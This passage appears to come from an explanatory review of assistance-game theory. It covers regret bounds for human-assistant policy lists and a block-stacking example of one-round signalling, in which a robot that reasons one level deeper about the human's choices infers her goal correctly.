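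The number of possible policy pairs is exponential, but the players can build up a list of human actions, each paired with a response. In each round, the human picks the best pair for her current $\theta$. An extra pair helps less when the list is already long, and efficient algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns can guarantee a fraction $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for this problem.

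They measure regret against 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over $T$ rounds, total regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on which sequences of human actions stand for which assistant policies, the bound on total regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, and halving the bound on average regret takes only four times as many rounds. The human's algorithm changes its policy rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt.

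In this model, no state carries over from one round to the next, so there are no transitions to learn. The reward function accounts for whatever the actions cause. The human has to know the reward of every pair of actions, while the assistant can learn from the rewards it sees. Letting the assistant see rewards is a strong assumption in a theory of assistance, since the original difficulty was that the assistant might never see one.

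Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the states and transitions but study games in which one human action can reveal what the human wants. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Goal X requires both new blocks to go at the side, while goal Y requires one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the human wants X and places her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is acting alone expects her to do this always if she wants X and half the time if she wants Y. If its prior probability of X was $b$, it updates this to $2b/(1+b)$. When $b$ is below 1/3, the result is less than 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and builds Y. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants Y. Neither move gets her X, however rational the robot assumes she is. Lazarski and Fernández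 Fisac call such a robot incorrigible.

Their algorithm has the robot reason one level further, by assuming that the human anticipates a somewhat noisy version of the first robot. If she wanted Y, placing her block on top would be safer, because the first robot would then be most likely to finish Y. A block at the side therefore signals X, and the signal is stronger the more rational the robot assumes she is. With $b=0.2$ and their default noise for the first robot, the probability of X after a side block is about 31% if her rationality parameter is 1, 71% if it is 5 and 95% if it is 10. It approaches 100% for a perfectly rational human.

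They prove that if every goal gets its own signal in this way, and sending it loses no value, the resulting policies are optimal for the whole game. Checking this takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, once the robot has worked out what it would do if it knew the goal.

Both players have to know the transition function, since the signals depend on what each expects the other to do next. Suppose the human wants X but wrongly believes that a block placed at the side will fall off, so she puts her block on top. The robot would become certain that she wants Y. Earlier critics argued that such robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least responds to what she does, so she has more control over the result. This control helps only if she knows what her actions will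 do.
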